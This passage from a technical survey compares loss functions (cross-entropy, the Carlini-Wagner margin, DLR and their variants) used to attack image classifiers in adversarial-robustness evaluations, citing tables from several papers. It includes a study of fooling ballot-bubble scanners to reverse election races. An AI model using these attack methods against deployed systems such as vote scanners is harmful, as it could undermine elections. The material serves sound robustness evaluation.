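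In another experiment, Yu and Xu ran PGD on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision, and the robust accuracy hardly changed. If rounding errors had been protecting the network from CE, higher precision should have made the attack stronger. They conclude that higher precision is no remedy, but a simpler reading is that rounding was not the main problem on this network.

MIFPE also changes the direction of the attack in exact arithmetic, which may explain the gain better. As the image nears the decision boundary, Δ shrinks and the rescaling stretches the other gaps between logits. Take the logits 3, 2.9 and 1, with the first class true. Ordinary CE gives the third class 13% of the gradient weight on the wrong classes. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, which reduces that share to about six billionths. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight over the wrong classes while the classifier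 is confident and, near the boundary, concentrates it on the wrong class with the highest logit.

Yu and Xu give another argument for keeping every logit in the loss. They chose scales at which only a set number of logits kept a non-zero probability, and the attack on the TRADES network became stronger as that number rose. However, the last logits to be included had probabilities close to the smallest number the floating-point format can store, so they could hardly affect the direction of a step. Changing the scale to include them also shifted the weights of the leading classes, which is a likelier reason for the improvement.

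### A best scale for each situation

Yu and Xu had found T = 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived a value instead. They start with an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded. Let t be the rescaled gap and c = t/Δ the factor that multiplies the logits. If they group the CE gradient by the gaps between neighbouring logits, the part that matters most is

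$$c\,\big(1 - p^{c}_{\pi_1}\big)\; \nabla_x\big(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1}\big)$$

where p^c is the probability after rescaling. The rounding error has a fixed upper bound, 2⁻²³ in single precision, so the relative error is smallest when the coefficient c(1 − p^c) is largest. A larger t increases c but makes 1 − p^c shrink exponentially, so the coefficient has a peak. With two classes, the peak satisfies t = 1 + e^{−t}, which gives t ≈ 1.28, not far from the earlier choice of 1.

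With more classes, the formula for the peak is

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}$$

The derivation mistakenly treats an intermediate function as linear in t, although B and S also depend on t through c. The formula is therefore an implicit equation for the best scale, which a program has to solve numerically, for example by repeated substitution.

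The analysis covers four situations, and the attack recomputes t* before every step.

| Situation | Best scale t* |
|---|---|
| Untargeted attack, classifier still right | peak of c(1 − p^c) for the top class |
| Untargeted attack, classifier already wrong | the larger of 1 and λΔ / (top logit − true logit) |
| Targeted attack, target not yet on top | the larger of 1 and λΔ / (top logit − target logit) |
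| Targeted attack, target on top | peak of c(1 − p^c) for the top class |

In the two middle rows, the coefficient keeps growing with t, so only underflow limits the scale. λ is the underflow threshold, 103.28 in single precision. Yu and colleagues call the resulting loss T-MIFPE and tested it only in untargeted attacks. Once an untargeted attack has fooled the classifier, the image already counts as misclassified, so only the first row could affect the robust accuracies they measured.

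The table below gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks after 100 iterations, next to the accuracy that AutoAttack reached with at least 4,900.

| Training method | CE | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

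The derived scale adds almost nothing to the improvement from rescaling. T-MIFPE gained less than 0.2 percentage points over MIFPE on every network tested, and it did slightly worse on two ImageNet networks. Every trial used the same random seed, so differences this small may be due to chance. On the network with MMA training, which tries to widen the distance from each image to the decision boundary, both rescaled CE losses missed adversarial examples for more than 7% of the images.

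### Ballot papers: saturation without a defence

The networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had no defence. The study considers a scanner that detects whether a voter has filled in a "bubble" on a US ballot, and an attacker who prints the ballots and wants some empty bubbles to count as votes. By its calculation, fooling the scanner on just one ballot in ten could reverse a race with a two-point margin if 12% of voters leave that race blank.

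The researchers trained six kinds of classifier on images of 40 × 50 pixels, from a linear support vector machine with 2,001 parameters to vision transformers with more than 56 million. One greyscale training set held 42,679 clearly empty or clearly filled bubbles. Another added 423,703 artificial marks close to the border between empty and filled. The networks classified almost all clear bubbles correctly.

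To see how often the networks' extreme confidence removed the gradient, the researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with CE on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. When trained only on clear bubbles, ResNet-20, a convolutional network, had a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 images. The support vector machine never had a zero gradient. They then ran APGD on ResNet-20 with increasing budgets, using CE and a modified DLR loss. DLR needs a third-largest logit, which a two-class network does not have, so they kept only the numerator, which is the CW loss.

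| Budget | Clear bubbles only: CE | Clear bubbles only: modified DLR | With borderline marks: CE | With borderline marks: modified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace an empty bubble with a filled one, so true robust accuracy at that budget is zero. CE still left accuracy at 100% on one version of the network and 64.4% on the other. On the second version, PGD and the momentum iterative method, an older attack that accumulates gradients over several steps, left accuracy at 16.6% at every budget.

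Results at an unlimited budget prove that the CE attacks failed, but they don't explain why. Rounding error is the best explanation, because the networks have only two classes, for which CE and CW give identical steps in exact arithmetic. The number of zero gradients also matches the number of images that survived. ResNet-20, trained on data that included borderline marks, had a zero gradient at the first step for 179 of 1,000 clear bubbles (17.9%), close to the 16.6% that PGD could not break. A small three-layer convolutional network trained on the same data had a zero gradient for 498 of the 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. At budgets of 32/255 and 64/255, its accuracy was 49.8% under attack with CE and 0% with the modified DLR loss.

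In the table, ResNet-20's accuracy under CE also rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger region contains every image in the smaller one. APGD's first step is twice the budget, so the measured accuracy probably rose because longer first steps carried more images to points where the gradient was zero.

The researchers traced one zero gradient by hand, calculating the last layer's output for two similar-looking borderline marks. The first had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8, and a zero gradient. The second had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a gap of 36.6, and a nonzero gradient. These gaps fit the thresholds above, but a gap of 97.8 doesn't guarantee a zero gradient. It gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which single precision can still store as a subnormal number. The gradient becomes zero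 only if the system discards subnormal numbers or a later multiplication shrinks the value further. At a gap of 36.6, the true-class term is already zero in single precision, so the gradient comes only from the wrong class's logit. Losing the true-class term may do little harm here, because the two logits are nearly equal and opposite, and raising one tends to lower the other.

Some NVIDIA processors speed up convolutions with a format that keeps only 10 binary digits after the leading one, and the researchers warn that this could make zero gradients more common. Zero gradients also occur in ordinary single precision. The researchers did not try double precision, which could easily store the probability at a gap of 97.8. They note that starting from a random point does not reliably prevent the problem, since the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

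On the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the one-step fast gradient sign method with CE reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 255/255. If every starting gradient had been zero, that attack could not have changed any pixels. The study does not discuss this discrepancy, but the attack may have run under different numerical settings.

The zero gradients did not always make the networks look more robust than they were. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, accuracy was 100% under both losses at 8/255, the largest change the researchers considered invisible on a screen. But the CE result was not evidence of robustness, because the CE attack had not changed the images.

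A printed attack must also still work after printing and scanning. At a budget of 16/255, which the researchers judged invisible on paper, the support vector machine misclassified every altered empty bubble once printed and scanned, and one of the transformers classified only 13.6% correctly. ResNet-20 still classified 96.2% correctly, although the digital attack had made it misclassify every empty bubble at 4/255.

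### Where cross-entropy helps

Saturation affects CE only while the classifier is confidently right. Once the image crosses the decision boundary, 1 − p_y is large, and CE keeps pushing the true class's probability towards zero. This extra push doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, which is already wrong, but it can help against a randomised defence. An adversarial example just across the boundary may fail on the next random draw, whereas one that leaves the true class with little probability is more likely to keep working.

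Croce and Hein use CE on randomised defences because it lowered robust accuracy more than DLR did in their tests. They tested six such models on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and three of them again at 4/255, and CE was the stronger loss in all nine comparisons. The largest difference was on JEM-0, a classifier that also learns how likely each image is, where robust accuracy was 7.19% under CE and 12.63% under DLR.

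But JEM-0 is weak evidence for the explanation because its random component had little influence, so Croce and Hein attacked it without averaging over random draws. They reused the same adversarial images on two related models, JEM-1 and JEM-10, which add random changes to the image before classifying it, so six of the nine comparisons use attacks made against JEM-0. For the other three, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, and CE's lead was smaller (0.6, 1.8 and 2.8 percentage points). The direction is consistent, but these results do not separate the effect of randomness from other differences between the losses.

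CE can also help at the start of an attack on an ordinary network. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) used CE to initialise APGD and DLR for the main search. Robust accuracy was lower than with DLR alone on all 12 networks they tested. Starting with DLR and then using CE made the attack weaker, and CE alone was weaker still.

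## The Carlini-Wagner margin: a direct goal that follows one rival class

The CW loss leaves out the softmax, so a confident classifier cannot shrink its gradient in the way that it shrinks the gradient of CE. If r is the runner-up class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CW} = \nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$$

The two logit gradients always have weights of 1 and −1, and every other class has a weight of zero.

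### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, were not using PGD. They wanted the smallest change δ that makes a network assign an image to a chosen class t, so they minimised

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where f is a penalty that falls to zero or below exactly when the network chooses t, and c sets the balance between the two terms. They compared seven penalties on 1,000 random cases, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each. The table gives the results on handwritten digits for four of the penalties, with the average l2 size of the successful changes.

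| Penalty based on | Random target: success | Random target: size | Hardest target: success | Hardest target: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Target's probability minus 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |

Cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, though it needed larger changes to the input. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but two of the probability-based penalties did worse because they often found none. The average change for those two is small, but it leaves out the hard cases on which they failed. The margin worked well only when computed from logits.

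Their explanation is that the target's logit rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial example, whereas its probability follows an S-shaped curve. The gradient of the cross-entropy penalty averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later, when the attack needed to keep the change small. This argument does not apply to PGD, which has no constant c and discards the size of the gradient. In PGD, any advantage of the logit margin must come from avoiding underflow and pointing the attack in a better direction.

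The PGD version replaces the target class with the true class and maximises the expression instead of minimising it. It also usually drops κ, the limit Carlini and Wagner used to stop the search once the target led by a chosen amount.

### The break of defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The developer trains a "teacher" network, then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, dividing the logits by a temperature T both times. Papernot and colleagues found that this shrank the gradients attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰, and they took this to explain the defence's success.

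Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the small gradients came from the large scale of the logits. The absolute values of a digit network's logits added up to 482 on average after distillation at T = 100, compared with 5.8 without distillation. They took an existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible, divided the logits by T before the softmax, and made two smaller adjustments. The attack then reached its target class on 96.4% of images, while the same attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network harder to fool.

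Their logit-margin attacks did not need the division, and succeeded against distilled networks on every image under all three distance measures they tried. Distillation did force the attacker to change the image more. For random targets, the average l2 change rose from 1.76 on ordinary digit networks to 2.2 on distilled ones, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised defence, accepts that attackers can evade the original.

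The attack that changes few pixels originally used raw logits too, but this was not enough because it gave all classes equal importance. It would reject a pixel change that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same change raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even when that class had no chance of being predicted. The larger logits of a distilled network made this problem worse. The margin avoids it by using only the two classes that currently decide the label.

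### What the maximum of the margin proves

The CW loss is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class, that is, when the input is misclassified. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the maximum loss over the allowed region is positive (ignoring ties). Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier.

Unlike the sign of the margin, the value of CE does not always determine whether an input is misclassified. With ten classes, a CE above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a misclassification, because the true class has a probability below one tenth. A CE below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct classification. Between these values, the input may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

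Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, repeats the argument and refers to a small model on which maximising CE fails. The model has two input values and three classes, with logits

$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The input is (0, −1), the first class is the true one, and the attacker may move the input by an l2 distance of up to 0.8. The logits start at 1, 0 and 0. Raising x₂ lowers the true logit. Changing x₁ raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the horizontal terms of the CE gradient cancel and the attack moves straight up.

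| | Input reached | Logits | CE | CW | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CE | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.2 | right |
| Highest margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 | wrong |

The adversarial example has a lower CE than the correctly classified point. CE has no other local maximum in this region, so restarting from random points would not help. The margin attack targets only one of the two wrong classes and moves diagonally, which lowers the true class's logit and raises the rival's.

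The failure depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits leaves every decision unchanged, but moves the point with the highest CE to about (±0.48, −0.36), where the model predicts a wrong class. The point with the highest margin does not move.

The theorem concerns the global maximum, which PGD may not find. In practice, Antoniou and colleagues found the margin to be the most reliable single loss on average, though CE beat it on some models.

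### Why rescaling does little harm

Croce and Hein point out that the CW loss is not scale-invariant and warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant α multiplies the CW loss and its gradient by α. In exact arithmetic, however, the attack produces the same images at any scale, because α disappears when PGD takes the gradient's sign or divides by its length, and APGD's step-size rule depends only on whether the loss has risen. With CE, the scale changes the direction of the step.

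Rescaling can therefore stop a CW attack only by pushing numbers outside the range the computer can store, which in single precision runs from roughly 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸ in size. The factor of 100 in defensive distillation is far from these limits, as are the logit gaps of up to about 25,000 in the neural level sets network, on which CW worked far better than CE. Smaller rounding errors can flip the sign of a gradient entry that is already close to zero, but they do not remove the whole gradient. Rescaling would make an attack's steps α times as long if the attack added the raw gradient to the image, but standard PGD does not do this.

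But CW fails badly on some networks. Across the models that Croce and Hein trained their attacks on, it was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, a gap that a constant scale factor cannot explain.

### The wrong rival

One cause is that the CW loss follows the highest-scoring wrong class, even if that class can never overtake the true class within the perturbation budget. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a single input value and three classes. Increasing the value brings one wrong class closer to the true class without overtaking it, while decreasing it lets the other wrong class overtake. A CW attack that starts where the first wrong class scores higher increases the value to the edge of the allowed region and stops there, with the input still classified correctly. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. In a version where fewer starting points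 lead to the class that can overtake, it succeeds only 25% of the time.

They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input value. PGD with two restarts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an adversarial example existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. The attack is thus less reliable against a classifier that rules out more of the wrong classes, as a good defence should.

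The runner-up can also change during a run, because the attack identifies it again at every step. A step chosen to raise class B's margin may raise class C's more, making C the next target. If the steps are small and the margins nearly linear, the attack cannot keep alternating between the two. The step for B already raised C's margin by more than any step can raise B's, and the best step for C raises it at least as much, so C stays ahead. Long steps or strongly curved logits can still make the target switch back and forth, but the greater danger is that the attack settles early on a class that cannot overtake the true one.

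### One target per run

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted PGD, maximises the targeted loss z_t − z_y for each wrong class t in turn. On a linear classifier, each of these losses is linear, so it has no false peaks in a convex region such as S(x), and one run per wrong class is certain to find an adversarial example if there is one. The CW loss is the maximum of these linear functions and can have several peaks. The guarantee extends to any network that is linear inside the allowed region, but not to networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which the ordinary margin does better.

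In experiments that follow this pattern, they gave MultiTargeted and a tuned version of ordinary PGD the same number of gradient steps on three public networks.

| Network | Budget | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

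The digit network is much less linear around the test images than the CIFAR-10 networks. An attack on it needs many starting points for each loss, but MultiTargeted has to divide its restarts among nine targets. On a smaller and more linear digit network, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack.

The choice of rival class can also change which model looks more robust. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, a network with "denoising" blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD than the same architecture without them. Under MultiTargeted, the two looked equally robust. Gowal and colleagues suggest that an attack could reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network, which would have made ordinary PGD miss more of its adversarial examples.

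Running an attack for every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. An evaluator can save time by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD on all three ImageNet networks and three of the four CIFAR-10 networks tested. Robey and colleagues' BETA attack targets every wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. On leading CIFAR-10 models, it matched AutoAttack's estimates and ran about five times as fast on average.

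### When one logit decides the step

An attack that chooses the right target can still fail by starting in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* traces this to the two terms of the margin. For each pixel value, the step depends on the sum of an entry from ∇z_r and an entry from −∇z_y. If the entries have opposite signs, the one with the larger magnitude decides which way the pixel moves. The paper calls the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

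In its one-dimensional example, the input starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Increasing the input lowers the true class's logit quickly and the rival's more slowly, so the margin rises at first. The attack therefore ends at +2, where the classifier is still right, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

The computed gradient is correct here, so this is a case of misdirection. If the logits were linear, following the margin would be the best way to make that rival win, however unequal the two terms were. The imbalance hurts the attack only when the logits curve enough inside the region to make the initial slope unreliable.

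#### Measuring the imbalance

The paper's measure, the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR), uses only the pixel values where the two terms have opposite signs. It adds up the absolute values of the margin's gradient where the rival's term is larger, giving r₁, and where the true class's term is larger, giving r₂:

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

Suppose that on three pixel values the rival's term is (3, −1, 2) and the true class's term is (−1, 4, 1). The rival dominates the first value, with a net gradient of 2, and the true class dominates the second, with a net gradient of 3. The third does not count because both terms have the same sign. The GIR is the ratio of the two net gradients, 3/2.

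A high ratio is a reason to look closer, but it does not show that an attack will fail. A network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, had a higher average ratio than one trained with "sensible" adversarial training. Yet the MART network kept 51.50% accuracy against the paper's own attack, while the other kept only 39.91%. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image, and it can change within a few steps.

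#### The margin decomposition attack

The attack divides each run of 100 steps into two stages.

1. Start from a random point in the allowed region.
2. For the first 20 steps, follow only one term. One run raises the highest wrong logit and ignores the true one, and the next run lowers the true logit and ignores the wrong ones.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, maximise the full margin from the point already reached.
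4. In each stage, begin with steps of 2ε and shrink them gradually towards zero.

A multi-targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of a fixed target class. The paper reports these attacks on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracies for six of them follow.

| Training method | CW | MultiTargeted | Margin decomposition | Multi-targeted decomposition | AutoAttack |
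|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 66.30% | 45.07% | 37.54% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 43.37% | 42.16% | 36.72% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.50% | 57.51% | 39.39% | 37.03% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.68% | 48.40% | 39.91% | 34.87% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 52.61% | 52.74% | 52.51% | 52.54% |
| Standard | 51.49% | 44.67% | 44.70% | 44.49% | 44.45% |

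On the first network, changing the target lowered accuracy by seven points, decomposing the margin lowered it by 28, and doing both lowered it by almost 36. A targeted form of DLR lowered accuracy to 37.53%, practically the same result, so an attack can get past the obstacle without decomposition. On 11 of the 17 networks, adding decomposition to a multi-targeted attack lowered accuracy further by only about 0.3 points or less.

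The CW column probably exaggerates the loss's weakness. On the network with standard adversarial training, CW left 51.49% accuracy and the paper's ordinary PGD attack left 45.32%, a much larger gap than is usual between the two losses on such networks. The new attack also benefited from its step size. It started with steps of 16/255, while ordinary PGD used fixed steps of 0.8/255, and smaller initial steps made the new attack weaker. Another experiment avoids the step-size problem by changing only the loss. In 20-step PGD attacks on the first four networks in the table, raising only the highest wrong logit caused more misclassifications than maximising the full margin. On the network with standard adversarial training, maximising the full margin worked better.

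#### Label smoothing as a cause

Three of the affected defences use label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class less than full probability and to share the rest evenly among the wrong classes. This tends to flatten the wrong classes' logits and so weaken their gradients. To test this, the researchers trained the same architecture with and without smoothing.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
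|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the PGD figures by 11 and 6 points without making either network harder to break. This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison across published defences, because those defences also differ in many other ways.

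The usual warning signs of obfuscated gradients did not appear on the four most affected networks. PGD beat the one-step attack, attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget succeeded on every image, and adversarial images computed on undefended networks fooled few of the defences. Randomly sampling 100,000 points around each surviving image found no adversarial examples. More computation helped the attack little. On the adversarial interpolation network, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%.

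SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, also did no better than PGD. It was estimating the slope of a similar loss, so it could fail in the same way. When the researchers ran it with the two-stage losses, its success rate on that network rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. So an attack that does not compute gradients is not always an independent check on one that does.

#### Bringing the other classes back

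Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, keep the two stages but replace the logit margin with a margin between probabilities, p_r − p_y. They start from the identity

$$z_r - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_r$$

The CW loss is thus CE plus the log-probability of the runner-up, and adding the two cancels the influence of every other class. The probability margin weights the two parts differently:

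$$\nabla_x (p_r - p_y) = p_y \,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_r \,\nabla_x \log p_r$$

The other classes now keep some influence, which fades as the runner-up's probability approaches that of the true class. Xie and colleagues report that their attack outperformed existing single attacks on leading robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. However, using probabilities again brings back saturation, because every weight in this gradient is close to zero when p_y is almost 1. The same kind of margin had failed on more than half of the random targets in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

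## The difference of logits ratio: immune to scale, but with failures of its own

The DLR loss takes account of a third class without converting logits to probabilities, by including the third-largest logit in its denominator. It contains no exponentials, so it cannot saturate as CE does. The denominator also changes the direction of the attack, which helps on some networks but hurts on most.

### Shifts, scales and the range of the loss

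Add a constant β to every logit, or multiply every logit by a positive constant α, and the DLR loss keeps its value:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(\alpha z + \beta) = \frac{\alpha\,(\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y)}{\alpha\,(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})} = \mathrm{DLR}(z)$$

A shift added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a positive scale factor cancels in the ratio. The logits (3, 1, 0), (3,000, 1,000, 0) and (103, 101, 100) all give a loss of −0.67. Shifts and positive scaling don't change the classifier's decision either, and Croce and Hein designed the loss to match it in this respect.

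While the classifier is right, the true class has the largest logit, and its lead over the second-largest logit cannot exceed its lead over the third-largest. The loss therefore lies between −1 and 0, reaching 0 at the decision boundary and −1 when the second and third logits are equal. Once the input is misclassified, the loss is positive, and it exceeds 1 if the true class falls below third place.

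DLR's immunity to a constant scale is an advantage over CE but not over CW, because in exact arithmetic PGD with CW takes the same steps at any constant scale. DLR has an advantage over CW when the scale varies between inputs. Suppose a defence multiplies the logits by a positive factor α(x) that depends on the image. The decisions stay the same, but the CW loss becomes α(x)m(x), where m is the original margin, and its gradient becomes α∇m + m∇α. Since m is negative while the classifier is right, the second term pushes the attack towards images with a smaller α. If α falls from 1 to 0.1, the logits (3, 1, 0) become (0.3, 0.1, 0) and the CW loss rises from −2 to −0.2, although the image is no closer to being misclassified. The defence doesn't change the DLR loss or its gradient.

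The scale of the logits also matters in attacks that look for the smallest successful change to an input, because they have to balance success against the size of the change. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tests for success in such an attack using DLR with its sign reversed, because a plain difference of logits depends on their scale.

A scale-free loss still doesn't measure robustness. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case average loss than one with almost none, whether the loss is CE, the margin or DLR. Suppose classifier A gets all 100 images right under attack, with a DLR of −0.01 each, while classifier B gets 95 wrong with a DLR of 0.01 each and five right with a DLR of −1 each. The average DLR is −0.01 for A and about −0.04 for B, so B looks harder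 to attack. Evaluators avoid this problem by counting misclassifications.

### The third class in the gradient

Croce and Hein chose the denominator to steer the attack towards points where the runner-up has almost caught up with the true class and the third class is well behind. They argue that this biases the attack towards changing the decision. The gradient shows what the bias costs. Write z₂ and z₃ for the second and third logits, and let r = (z_y − z₂)/(z_y − z₃), which is DLR with its sign reversed. While the classifier is right, the quotient rule gives

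$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_3}\Big[\nabla_x z_2 - (1-r)\,\nabla_x z_y - r\,\nabla_x z_3\Big]$$

PGD discards the positive factor in front. The remaining direction raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the logits of the true class and the third-ranked class, whose combined downward weight equals the upward weight on the runner-up. Near the boundary, r is close to 0 and the direction approaches that of CW. Further away, the third-ranked class can receive most of the downward weight.

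The table compares the weights that the three losses put on the gradients of the true-class, runner-up and third-class logits, in that order. Each set is scaled so that the runner-up's weight is 1.

| Loss | Logits (10, 6, 5) | Logits (10, 6, −10) | Logits (10, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | −1.37, 1, 0.37 | −1, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| CW | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.2, 1, −0.8 | −0.8, 1, −0.2 | 0, 1, −1 |

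The CE gradient raises the third-largest logit, the CW loss does not depend on it, and the DLR gradient lowers it. An attack with DLR can therefore increase its loss without getting any closer to a misclassification. With the true class first, the logits (10, 6, 5) give a DLR of −0.8 and the logits (10, 6, −10) give −0.2, but the margin is −4 in both cases. The margin can even get worse. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit and lowers the third logit at the same rate, and leaves the runner-up unchanged. At (10, 6, 5), the DLR gradient is four times as large in magnitude for the third logit as for the true logit, so the attack brightens the pixel and the true class's lead grows.

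This misdirection partly corrects itself, because as the third-largest logit falls, r falls too and weight moves back to the true class. But the third-largest logit can only fall as far as the fourth before another class takes its place. If many wrong classes have similar logits, the attack has to push all of them down before the weights change much.

The worst case is a tie between the second and third logits. Then r is 1, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is zero, and the attack only pushes the logits of the two wrong classes apart. The loss is −1 for both (10, 9, 9) and (10, 0, 0), even though the first image is much closer to the boundary. As the two wrong logits separate, the gradient on the true logit returns, but it is weak at first.

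### The targeted version and its fourth logit

For a chosen wrong class t, Croce and Hein use

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

With the original denominator, the loss for a target class in third place would be exactly −1 whatever the logits, so its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this.

The targeted difference of logits ratio loss can also make the attack try to raise the true class's logit when it should lower it. Let z_y be the true class's logit, z_t the target's logit, and m the average of the third and fourth largest logits. While the classifier is right, the derivative of the loss with respect to z_y is (m − z_t)/(z_y − m)². The attack maximizes the loss, so this derivative should be negative, but it is positive when z_t is below m. For example, with logits (10, 6, 5, 4, 0) and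 the last class as the target, raising the true logit from 10 to 20 increases the loss from −1.82 to −1.29. If no logits are tied, seven of the nine possible targets on a ten-class dataset start with z_t below m. The attack also raises the target's logit, and the derivative becomes negative once the target reaches third place.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR from five random starts with one targeted run for each of nine classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced robust accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons, usually by one to four percentage points but by 12.5 on one network. Part of this gain may come from the targeted attack using 900 iterations per image instead of 500. On handwritten digits, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe the choice for users of APGD as one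 between a fast but weaker untargeted attack and a very effective targeted one that takes a lot of computation.

Targeted DLR was also the most reliable of the four attacks in AutoAttack. On the network where it did worst, it left robust accuracy less than 12 percentage points higher than the strongest of the four did, whereas the gap for APGD with CE reached 89 points. The CE attack had only one run per image, but a gap that large can't be due to too few restarts.

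The targeted loss needs at least four classes. The untargeted loss needs three, which is why *Busting the Paper Ballot* used only the numerator. Changing the denominator would not fix the two-class case. If a loss of two logits stays the same when both are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, it depends only on which logit is larger, so it is flat on both sides of the boundary. A tie among the top three logits would also make the denominator zero. The attack library Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator of the targeted loss, which prevents division by zero.

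### Averages that depend on a few networks

Croce and Hein tested each loss on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness, with 100 iterations and five starts. The table gives the average robust accuracy for APGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Attack | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
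| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

They call DLR the more stable loss because, when each loss was used with its best version of PGD or APGD, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

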